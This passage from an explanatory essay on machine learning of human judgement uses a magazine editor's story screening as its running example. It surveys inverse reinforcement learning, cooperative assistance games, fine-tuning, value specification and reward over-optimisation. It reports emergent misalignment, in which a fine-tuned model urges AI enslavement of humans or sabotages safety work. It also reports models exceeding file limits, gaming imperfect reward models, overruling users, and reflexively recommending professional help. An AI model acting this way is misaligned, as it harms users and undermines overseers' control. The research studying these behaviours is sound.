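Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner that prefers simple explanations wouldn't reject the perverse editor in the fourth row, even though she seems absurd. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Anyone who has a goal and a planner can work out the behaviour by running the planner on the goal. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
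2. Given a description of the behaviour, the explanations in the last three rows of the table take only a few extra lines of code. They are therefore among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs. So every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.
4. A sensible explanation also has to include which of the person's choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. This is extra information, so the sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones.

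The second and third steps depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is just "0", but they would have to know the answer already. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that biases have a lot of detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Even if the fourth step is wrong, the third means that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

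Nobody building a screening program would take the perverse editor seriously. The theorem shows only that their reasons for dismissing her must come from something other than her behaviour. This becomes a practical problem when sensible people disagree about what to assume, as they might about her evenings.

Examining how a person reaches a decision could help reveal what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants money, she calls because her cards suggest she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she calls because his manner suggests he has the better hand. Opposite goals thus lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This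 would work only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "manner" really represented those things, and human brains have no such labels.

### Doing better than the person

A publisher who only wants the editor's verdicts can ignore all this, because a program can learn that she rejects more stories after five and do the same. The problem is harder if he wants the program to avoid her mistakes. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrates this with the "easy goal inference problem". A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that data and computing power aren't obstacles, and Christiano considered it far from solved.

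Christiano argues that more accurate models of people don't solve this problem. A perfectly accurate model of the editor would reject good stories in the evening, just as she does. To improve on her, the program needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore says that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Nobody wants a machine to infer reproductive success as the goal, even though a biologist might say that the brain is optimising it.

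Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists imitated the psychologists and were slightly more accurate, but they also depended on an assumption about error. The models were weighted sums, so they left out everything in the ratings that didn't fit a fixed formula, in effect treating it as error. Goldberg could check this assumption against the patients' diagnoses. A program that applied the editor's morning standard all day would also be more consistent than she is, but whoever chose that standard would have assumed, without such a check, that her evening verdicts were the mistakes.

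Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people choose fairly well. The success with Google Maps fits this. He doubts such models will work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread widely and people are much worse at getting what they want.

### Saying what counts as a mistake

One response is to state an assumption about error and check whether it gives sensible results. The noise formula is such an assumption, but it fits the editor's choices poorly. If tiredness lowers β, her choices become more random, and a completely random editor would accept half the pile. She normally accepts very few stories, so more noise should make her accept more in the evening, but she accepts fewer. A program that allowed only for this kind of noise would infer that her standards had risen, even if she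 was just tired and rejecting anything that needed a second look.

The example illustrates a general weakness of methods that treat human error as random noise. Noise averages out over many choices, but a mistake that people make repeatedly does not, and the program will interpret it as a preference. The program may give no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed model of behaviour is false, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own.

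Some researchers add particular biases to the model, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate them along with the preferences. This works if they have thought of the right biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. A learner with this assumption attributes some failures to people saving effort, and gives more weight to decisions that people took longer over.

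This makes the fatigue explanation for the editor's choices more definite. If she is saving effort, her extra rejections should fall mostly on stories that need slow reading, and she should make fewer of them when she gives each story more time. If she is applying a stricter standard, her extra rejections should depend less on reading time. Interpreting the evidence still requires an assumption, since a strange enough goal could produce the same pattern, but the assumption is plausible and the publisher can see what it implies.

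Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar proposals and thought them extremely difficult to carry out. They were also wary of explaining biases as good solutions to problems that our ancestors faced, because this assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

### A machine that doesn't know the goal

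A program could also remain uncertain about the editor's goal and ask her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot tries to satisfy her goals without adopting them. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

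A robot helps a person more when it understands her better, so she has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51.

- If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02. A robot that expects her to make whatever is worth most to her learns that she prefers staples, but not by how much. Its average guess is that a staple is worth 0.75, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her.
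- If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00. The robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

She gives up 0.02 herself and gains 4.1 from the robot. So doing the task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach, though standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do it that way. In simulations of a robot navigating a map, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better idea of the goal than efficient ones. The robot did best when it expected good but imperfect choices. It learned nothing if it expected random choices, and if it expected perfect ones, too many goals led to the same path.

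People's choices can be more informative when they are meant to teach, but they are also harder to interpret. When the editor accepts a borderline ghost story, she may like it, or she may want to show the program that ghost stories aren't excluded. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses models from cognitive science to help a robot take such teaching into account. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what a robot learns from a person's action also depends on its model of her whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

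Most early experiments involved about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of the block-building video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house, but only the player knows what house to build. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A simulated player completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 actions when working alone, and 80 per cent with 158 actions when helped by the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

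Laidlaw and colleagues see this as an alternative to training assistants on human ratings, which rewards answers that fool the rater and discourages clarifying questions. But they acknowledge that their assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave when they have a given goal. This model is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, so the uncertain machine still relies on assumptions about human error. Their players also had a definite house to build. An editor facing a new kind of story may have no such plan, and she might only start to form a view when she answers the program's question.

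The assistant also needs an initial idea of what people are likely to want. In Minecraft, that idea came from a collection of houses. For matters of taste, developers might start with a description of the person. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, had 241 people and 200 language-model agents with personality profiles place ideas on scales, such as a beach between "calm" and "crowded". People agreed only slightly more with the agent whose traits were closest to theirs than with a random one. A personality questionnaire would therefore give the screening program little information about the editor's judgement.

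A program that asks questions won't necessarily follow the answers. If it infers that the editor misjudges stories in the evening, serving her goal would mean overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such overruling as the darker side of building robots that serve what people want instead of what they say. If the program's model of her errors is wrong, it will overrule her when she is right.

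### Preferences or standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most work on value learning has wrongly targeted people's preferences. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another. Without the reasons behind it, a learner can't tell how the person would want it to extend to something new. In their view, people construct preferences from values such as honesty or beauty, so a system should learn about those values and how people weigh them.

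They add that people sometimes have no preference to infer. An editor may be unable to say whether a good ghost story is better than a good war story, yet not think them equally good. If they were equal, cutting one dull sentence from the ghost story should make it better than the war story. If she still can't choose, the stories are hard to compare in a way that no pair of scores can represent. The comparison formula gives a difference of zero both for stories that are equally good and for stories that are hard to compare.

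Preferences also change, sometimes through reflection and sometimes through pressure or habit, and it is unclear whether an assistant should serve a person's old preferences or new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate. A general assistant, for example, should act as a good assistant would, admitting when it doesn't know what someone wants, leaving hard choices to them, and refusing to help them harm others.

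Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training on comparisons already works partly in this way. Raters for a chatbot usually say which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would enjoy more. The paper calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Similarly, when the editor compares two stories, she judges which is better for the magazine, not which she would rather read in her own time.

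This offers another way to handle her stricter judgements in the evening. The magazine could decide that a story's chances shouldn't depend on when she reads it. The program would then apply one standard all day, and nobody would need to know why she gets stricter. Using either her morning or her evening standard would be fair in this sense, so someone at the magazine would have to choose between them, perhaps by rereading some of the disputed stories with her.

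The proposal doesn't remove the need to identify mistakes, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a machine can learn a standard from comparisons, and a tired editor can misapply the magazine's standard as easily as she can misjudge her own taste. The advantage is that her colleagues can discuss whether she misapplied the standard, but can say little about what she privately wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to learning a reward function for narrow tasks where people readily weigh one thing against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Screening stories for one magazine may be close to such a task, except when the stories are hard to compare.

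A learned standard can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their argument and points out that the usual training methods fix the comparisons at the time of collection, so the finished model reflects the norms of that time while people's norms continue to change. This happens whether the model's builders think of the comparisons as the editor's preferences or as the magazine's standard.

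## What a language model brings to the labels

In most of the examples so far, the screening program has learned only from the editor's files. A magazine setting one up in 2026 would probably start with a language model already trained on a vast number of stories, along with reviews, advice to writers and arguments about whether an ending works. Such a model can make a passable assessment of a story before it is given any labels. The magazine would therefore use the editor's labels mostly to pick out her judgement from the many that the model has partly absorbed from human writing, rather than to build a sense of good fiction from nothing.

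### Picking one judge out of many

Pretraining makes a model more likely to learn some rules than others when several fit its labels. People who write about fiction often praise endings that follow from what the characters do, and hardly ever praise a story for running over 4,000 words. A model that has learned to predict such writing may therefore be more likely to learn the rule about endings than the rule about length, even if the editor's labels fit both equally well.

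Suppose the model can judge either like a literary editor or like a typical voter on a popular story site, and starts out twice as likely to judge like the voter. Suppose also that each of the editor's labels is 1.5 times as probable if a literary editor is judging. After ten labels, the odds in favour of the literary editor are

½ × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 29 to 1

The same calculation is less encouraging if the editor's taste is rare. If the model is initially a million times as likely to judge like the voter as like the editor, it takes about 34 labels just to make the two equally likely. If nothing in the model's training data resembles her taste, the labels can't select it and have to teach it from the beginning.

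Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, and nobody can list all the judges a model can imitate. But some researchers describe fine-tuning roughly this way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarises a proposal that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

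### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning a model needs. They made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a pretrained model with 65 billion adjustable numbers on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. People who compared its answers with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judged LIMA's equal or better 43 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

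Later work suggested that this conclusion was too general. In the same year, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but closer tests showed that the models had picked up its confident style and little of its accuracy. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues found that models kept improving at mathematics, coding and reasoning as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model how an assistant talks, and raters who respond to style can easily mistake this for greater ability.

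Teaching a model expert judgement seems to take more than changing its style. Gong and colleagues' models could do little better than guess at journal tiers until they were trained on thousands of labelled pitches. An editor who hopes that a pretrained model will need few labels could check by measuring its agreement with her after 50, 500 and 5,000 labels. If agreement stops rising early, the model has learned either her taste or that of a similar judge, and testing it on unfamiliar stories would help to show which.

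### When a narrow lesson spreads

If a few labels can bring out a whole character, they may also bring out traits that nobody labelled. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When they then asked the model open questions on subjects other than programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of questions selected to show the effect, about 20 per cent of its answers were like this, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

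The training examples fit at least two descriptions of the assistant, that it writes insecure code or that it doesn't mind harming people. The narrower description would account for every example, so the model didn't need the broader one to fit the data. It may have moved towards the broader one because, in the books and online text it was trained on, people who secretly sabotage a stranger's software tend to be malicious in other ways too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* concludes that imitation of the trained task doesn't explain such results well. The paper also describes models that began to misbehave in several ways at about the same point in training, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

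About 80 per cent of the answers were still acceptable, even on questions chosen to reveal the problem, so the training had made the model behave badly more often but not consistently.

A magazine could have a milder version of this problem. If the editor trains the program on her rejection letters as well as her verdicts, and the letters are curt because she writes fifty in an afternoon, the program might learn only to be brief. It might also learn to treat writers with contempt, and start to mark down stories by beginners. This is speculation, but the experiments with code are a good reason to check what a program does outside its training task.

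### Did GPT-4 show that values are easy to convey?

If a model has learned ordinary human judgement from text, conveying human values to a machine might be much easier than people once feared. Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), published in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should now consider the problem easier than they had before.

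Barnett didn't accuse them of believing that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He distinguished understanding those values from solving what he called the value identification problem. A machine that understands what people value might still lie about it or say nothing. Solving the problem requires something people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as if they had asked an ordinary person. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to this because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when their literal words suggested something else.

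He also collected evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, which is also the point of the wishes argument.

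Barnett quotes Soares as saying that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. Soares also recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky similarly replied that his essay on wishes was about how much would have to get into the AI's preferences. He wrote that a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but that they would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at what the evaluator approves of. Barnett answered that this did not contradict his claim, which was only that one part of the problem was easier than MIRI had said.

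Part of the disagreement comes from an expectation about when AI would understand language. Bensinger had argued that programmers would have to write a machine's goals while it was still too simple to understand them, and that once it was clever enough to see what they had meant, it would still pursue what they had written. He later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Developers can now explain what they want to a system that understands the explanation but is not yet very powerful, before they decide what to train it to do. Barnett seems right on this point, and it matters a good deal for anyone trying to convey a judgement.

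Barnett's standard is lower than the editor's, however. He asked for the moral judgement of an average person, which people have written about a great deal. A model can meet that standard and still be unable to pick which of two good ghost stories belongs in a particular magazine. An evaluator that answers people's questions adequately may also fail when another system optimises against it. A system that searches hard for outcomes the evaluator scores highly will tend to find ones it scores wrongly, as happens when a program optimises an incomplete objective. Barnett's critics made this point too, arguing that more powerful systems need more exact specifications.

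A year later, Barnett regretted how he had written the essay and restated its main idea more simply. Many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had imagined a system that would follow a flawed instruction rigidly, with terrible results, but the language models people were actually using mostly did what the user intended. This point is about what the models do as well as what they understand, so it partly answers MIRI's reply. MIRI could still respond that behaving well in ordinary conversation is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would aim at.

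### Knowing and acting

Mirsky's managing editors could predict what would excite him without being excited by it themselves. A language model can be in a similar position with any standard it has read about. It may correctly predict that the editor would find a story's ending sentimental, yet write that same ending when asked for a story for her, because its training has rewarded warm conclusions. Asking it to predict her verdicts would test whether it knows her standard, but to find out whether it acts on that standard, one would have to look at what it writes or accepts when nobody has mentioned her.

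Language models often fail to act on principles they can state. *Self-CTRL* (2026) attributes this to their usual training, which rewards good answers to individual requests but does nothing to make a model's explanations agree with its decisions. The paper describes two ways to make them agree. Explanation training changes the model's explanations of itself until they predict its behaviour, while behaviour training changes its behaviour until it fits the model's stated principles. In one setting, the behaviour is a response to a safety-related request, and the explanation is a general rule for handling such requests.

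Suppose the screening program reports that it rejects clichés but accepts many of them. Explanation training would teach it to report that it often accepts them, which would at least warn the editor. Behaviour training would teach it to reject them. Either method would make the program's explanations match its behaviour without a person labelling every case, since the model can generate both. But a program can be consistent in this way and still apply a principle that isn't the editor's, such as a rule against sad endings.

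Developers of the most capable models worry about the gap between understanding an instruction and following it, because these models can take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose a developer tells a model to change only certain files, and in a test it changes others. It may have misinterpreted the limits, or it may have interpreted them correctly and disregarded them. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but would do little in the second, where the model could already have stated the limits correctly.

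An AI might act well without having humanlike motives. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares the problem to image recognition. Image models classify pictures in ways that are somewhat alien to us, and changes too small for a person to notice can fool them, but they are reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike those they trained on. An AI with strange motives might likewise keep behaving acceptably in new situations. The essay takes a more hopeful view of this than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but still describes relying on such motives to stop systems cleverer than people from seeking power over them as extremely dangerous. A magazine would have much less to lose, so an alien screening program might be good enough if it kept agreeing with the editor.

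### Davies's three conditions

A model whose behaviour matches a standard perfectly may or may not contain anything that corresponds to that standard. Budding (2025) examines this question in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because its rules sit in a database that the program consults. Conformity requires only that a system's behaviour fit the rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, so conformity doesn't explain why it gives the answers it does.

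Davies's middle category is a rule that nobody has written into the system but that describes a real cause of its behaviour. He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, the same internal mechanism produces all of them. One mechanism should lie behind every answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however the user words the question. A network that had memorised each question separately would fail.
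- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings share some property inside the system, which sends them all to that mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks would fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no single internal mark that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same processing, even if nothing in them is identical.

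Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues for causal systematicity. They looked for where an early language model stores facts by scrambling its internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence about, say, where the Space Needle is. They then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Next they altered the model's stored numbers at the place they had found, so that it would put the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change usually carried over to rewordings of the sentence and mostly left unrelated facts alone. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin generates text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorised separate sentences, editing one should have left the others unchanged.

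Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others changed facts that should have stayed the same. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact. So the method may change the answer without locating what normally produces it.

Many rules can fit the same labels, and Davies's conditions let a researcher test rules that behaviour alone can't separate. If the screening program has a single internal mechanism for noticing clichés, suppressing it should change the program's verdict on every story with clichés and leave unchanged its verdict on stories with weak endings. That result would be better evidence of what the program responds to than any score on held-out stories.

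Satisfying the three conditions would not show that the program has the editor's judgement. Davies uses "tacit" for the way a system stores a rule, while the editor's judgement is tacit because she can't state her criteria. The location of the Eiffel Tower isn't tacit in the second sense, since anyone who knows it can say it. A mechanism for spotting clichés could satisfy all three conditions and still mark the wrong phrases, so researchers would have to compare the program's verdicts with the editor's on altered stories.

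### What never reaches the page

The facts in these experiments appear in print thousands of times, but Harry Collins's doubts about language models concern what people learn from one another before anyone writes it down. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), he accepts that these models come closer to joining human society than any earlier AI, because they absorb language and can keep up as it changes. He also thinks that a person who talks with experts for long enough can gain nearly all of their understanding without their practical skill. He learned gravitational wave physics that way, and twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as a physicist would.

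Collins argues that a language model's education differs from a child's mainly in where it starts. A child first learns from a few trusted people who call the same thing by the same name each time, and Collins speculates that this is how we acquire the idea of truth. School and specialist training later build on this. A language model starts partway through the school stage, with everything on the internet at once, and receives conspiracy theories and textbooks alike as text. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

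Collins considers the objection that the model's real defect is a lack of consciousness. He asks us to imagine a conscious human baby, miraculously able to read, raised only on the internet. He thinks this baby wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either.

On this account, developers who pay people to label toxic text or rank answers act as surrogate parents, giving the model a late substitute for an upbringing. Collins calls this "retrospective" socialisation and compares it with the old practice of writing rules into programs by hand. The comparison isn't quite right, because a hand-written rule affects only the cases it mentions, whereas the experiments on emergent misalignment show that labels about one thing can change how a model behaves in many others. Labels are therefore more like an upbringing than Collins allows, though also harder to control.

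A referee told Collins that his paper was out of date before it appeared, because a newer ChatGPT didn't make the same mistakes about his books. Collins answered that a fix is interesting only if someone can explain how it works. He admitted that he wasn't up to date with the technology.

### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of judgement that depends on conversation. Collins had sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. A physics professor had written it. One recipient called it professional, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. None of them intended to follow it up, and Collins used their answers and his own knowledge of the field to list the reasons:

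- their training had directed their attention elsewhere
- the style seemed wrong in ways they couldn't pin down
- they had never heard of the journal
- they had never heard of the author
- they had never come across this or similar work by him
- he had little record of scientific achievement
- the journal and paper cited a small circle of the same people
- it looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause they considered long dead

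Collins and Thorne say these criteria are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists acquire them in small groups whose conversations no language model can join. The physicists knew that ignoring such papers was risky, and one said he might be missing an unknown Einstein. A rule that rejected everything unusual would shut out new ideas along with cranks, so part of the skill is knowing when a wild claim deserves a brief look.

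Several of the reasons don't seem very tacit, though, since the physicists stated most of them when asked. A program could look up whether anyone cites the journal and what else the author has published, although someone would have to decide how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone. They don't report trying the obvious test, which is to give a model the paper and ask whether it is worth reading. They did ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no, but the written record overwhelmingly supports that answer.

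The example is more convincing about a field's newest ideas. If physicists began to doubt a detector design over lunch in March and published nothing until December, a model trained only on the published literature would have no information about their doubts in June. The editor and her colleagues may likewise have told each other they are tired of stories told by ghosts, though no guideline mentions it yet. Her recent labels would reflect that change in taste. Labels can therefore supply some of what pretraining lacks, because they record the effects of conversations that nobody wrote down.

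Another possibility is to give models the conversations themselves. Collins and Thorne expect the technology to allow this, and think a model placed in a community of physicists might learn much as Collins did. But it would lack the general physics training that comes before specialising. They also worry about a model learning from all speech without the boundaries scientists use to decide whose opinion counts. The magazine could avoid this problem by recording only its own editorial meetings.

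### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tried to trick language models with a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In 2023, Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, though the contestant could have seen the car through the glass. A year or so later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

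So in April 2025 they set the game after the apocalypse, among a few survivors, and left everything else unchanged. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. For anyone who wants a goat, the chances reverse:

| Choice | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|
| Stay with box A | 2/3 |
| Switch to box B | 1/3 |
| Take the opened box C, if the rules allow it | certain |

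All 20 models on the panel advised switching to B, including several that work through a problem before answering. Some mentioned the apocalypse only to say that it made no difference. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to people, then asked them the question, and got 14 replies. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the standard solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more than a car.

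Even counting the discarded replies, ten out of 14 is still far from none out of 20. But the human panel was small, and the researchers chose which replies to keep after reading them. Some of the ten also got the probabilities wrong, but they noticed that someone who mentions an apocalypse probably has a reason for it. The models' training data surely included the fact that survivors need food more than cars, but the models failed to use it, like Ryle's chess player, who doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it.

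Collins and Thorne conclude more generally that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more solutions for them to absorb. They accept that better designs and training also help, but expect models to keep failing on new kinds of question. Their own account contains a counterexample. Collins once kept the boxes opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled this "perfectly", although probably few people had discussed that version. Collins and Thorne say they still don't know how it did this.

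Newer models may well do better on the apocalypse question, and Collins and Thorne predicted that they would within a year or two. But the improvement would be hard to interpret, because a model that mentions the goat's milk could have been trained on their paper. The blogger chorrocks discusses a similar question in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, which went round the internet in 2026. The question is whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away, and the answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Users found that leading models of the time didn't get this right consistently, so models newer than those Collins and Thorne tested still had the weakness. These trials were informal, and a famous question soon stops being a useful test. A fairer test would use a large set of new puzzles that the researchers never publish, and give them to each generation of models and to people who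 haven't seen them. If models improved on puzzles that nobody had written about, Collins and Thorne's explanation would not be enough.

### Constitutions that give reasons

A language model that has read a great deal about good conduct can use general instructions that would have been useless to an expert system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a written list of principles, and was then trained further on an AI's judgements of which answers fitted the principles better. The list was short and mostly gave instructions without explaining them.

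The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and reads more like a letter to a new colleague. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Elsewhere it mostly explains considerations for the model to weigh in each case. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that it is harder to talk a model out of following them. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic thinks that asking for judgement makes better use of the model's existing understanding of good conduct.

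Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a rule besides the behaviour it requires. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to feelings, even when this doesn't help the person. The model could learn that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people, and apply that lesson elsewhere. Emergent misalignment raises the same concern, though here the trained behaviour looks responsible.

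Reasons help a reader apply a rule to new cases. If the editor tells the program only that she never takes Christmas stories, it may reject any story with snow in it. If she adds that the magazine doesn't appear in winter, it can infer that a New Year's Eve story is also unsuitable, and that a passing mention of Christmas in a story about a lighthouse is harmless. The explanation works only because the program's training already covered calendars and holidays. Ryle's regress still applies, since a reader needs judgement to apply a reason, and Anthropic is relying on pretraining to have supplied that judgement.

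This makes a constitution less useful for holding anyone to account, because a writer can't check whether a program weighed a dozen considerations sensibly, even if she has read them all.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the reasons given for conduct affect what a model learns from it. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of their model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This model did not show the broad misalignment, even though the code was as insecure as before and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Later in 2025, Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples that openly asked for the bad behaviour. When they removed the instruction after training, the model showed much less of that behaviour than a model trained without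 it. In both cases the added words gave the model an explanation of its conduct that didn't involve having a bad character.

These experiments show that a reason can stop a bad lesson from spreading, but not that reasons help a good lesson spread as its author intended. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* notes growing interest in teaching models the rationale behind good behaviour, and cites 2026 work that trains models on documents explaining that rationale. Gong and colleagues' reasoning model did worse than the models that gave the journal tier directly, but its reasoning wasn't the experts' own, so the result is weak evidence of what good explanations could add.

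The magazine could run the comparison itself by training two copies of the same model on the editor's verdicts and giving one of them her one-sentence explanation of what had bothered or pleased her about each story. Both would probably do well on ordinary submissions. The interesting result would be how they judged the stories under 1,000 words, which she had never labelled.

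## Cases that no human labelled or can assess

The editor could decide how to judge the stories under 1,000 words by reading some of them. She can't do this when there are too many cases to read, or when a verdict depends on facts she can't discover. Anyone who uses a program in those cases relies on judgements that nobody has checked.

### How the score rises while the stories get worse

Suppose the magazine decides to publish stories by a language model. It trains a reward model on the editor's comparisons, has the language model write n stories, and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. They can also use reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring stories. Either way, too much optimisation can make the stories worse:

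1. The reward model is fairly accurate about stories like those the editor compared, though it overrates some and underrates others.
2. Choosing high scores favours good stories, but it also favours overrated ones.
3. As optimisation continues, the stories become less like those she compared. She liked an occasional twist, so perhaps they now have three twists each. She never compared such stories, so nothing has corrected the reward model's scores for them.
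4. The score keeps rising, because the system keeps whatever raises it. But by now it is mostly adding twists, and she would like each new batch less than the last.

This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. Two curves fitted what they found:

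- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the large model's average score, which here counts as true quality. The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from what the language model originally produced. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly errors in the reward model reduce it as d grows.

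For best-of-n sampling, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve gives:

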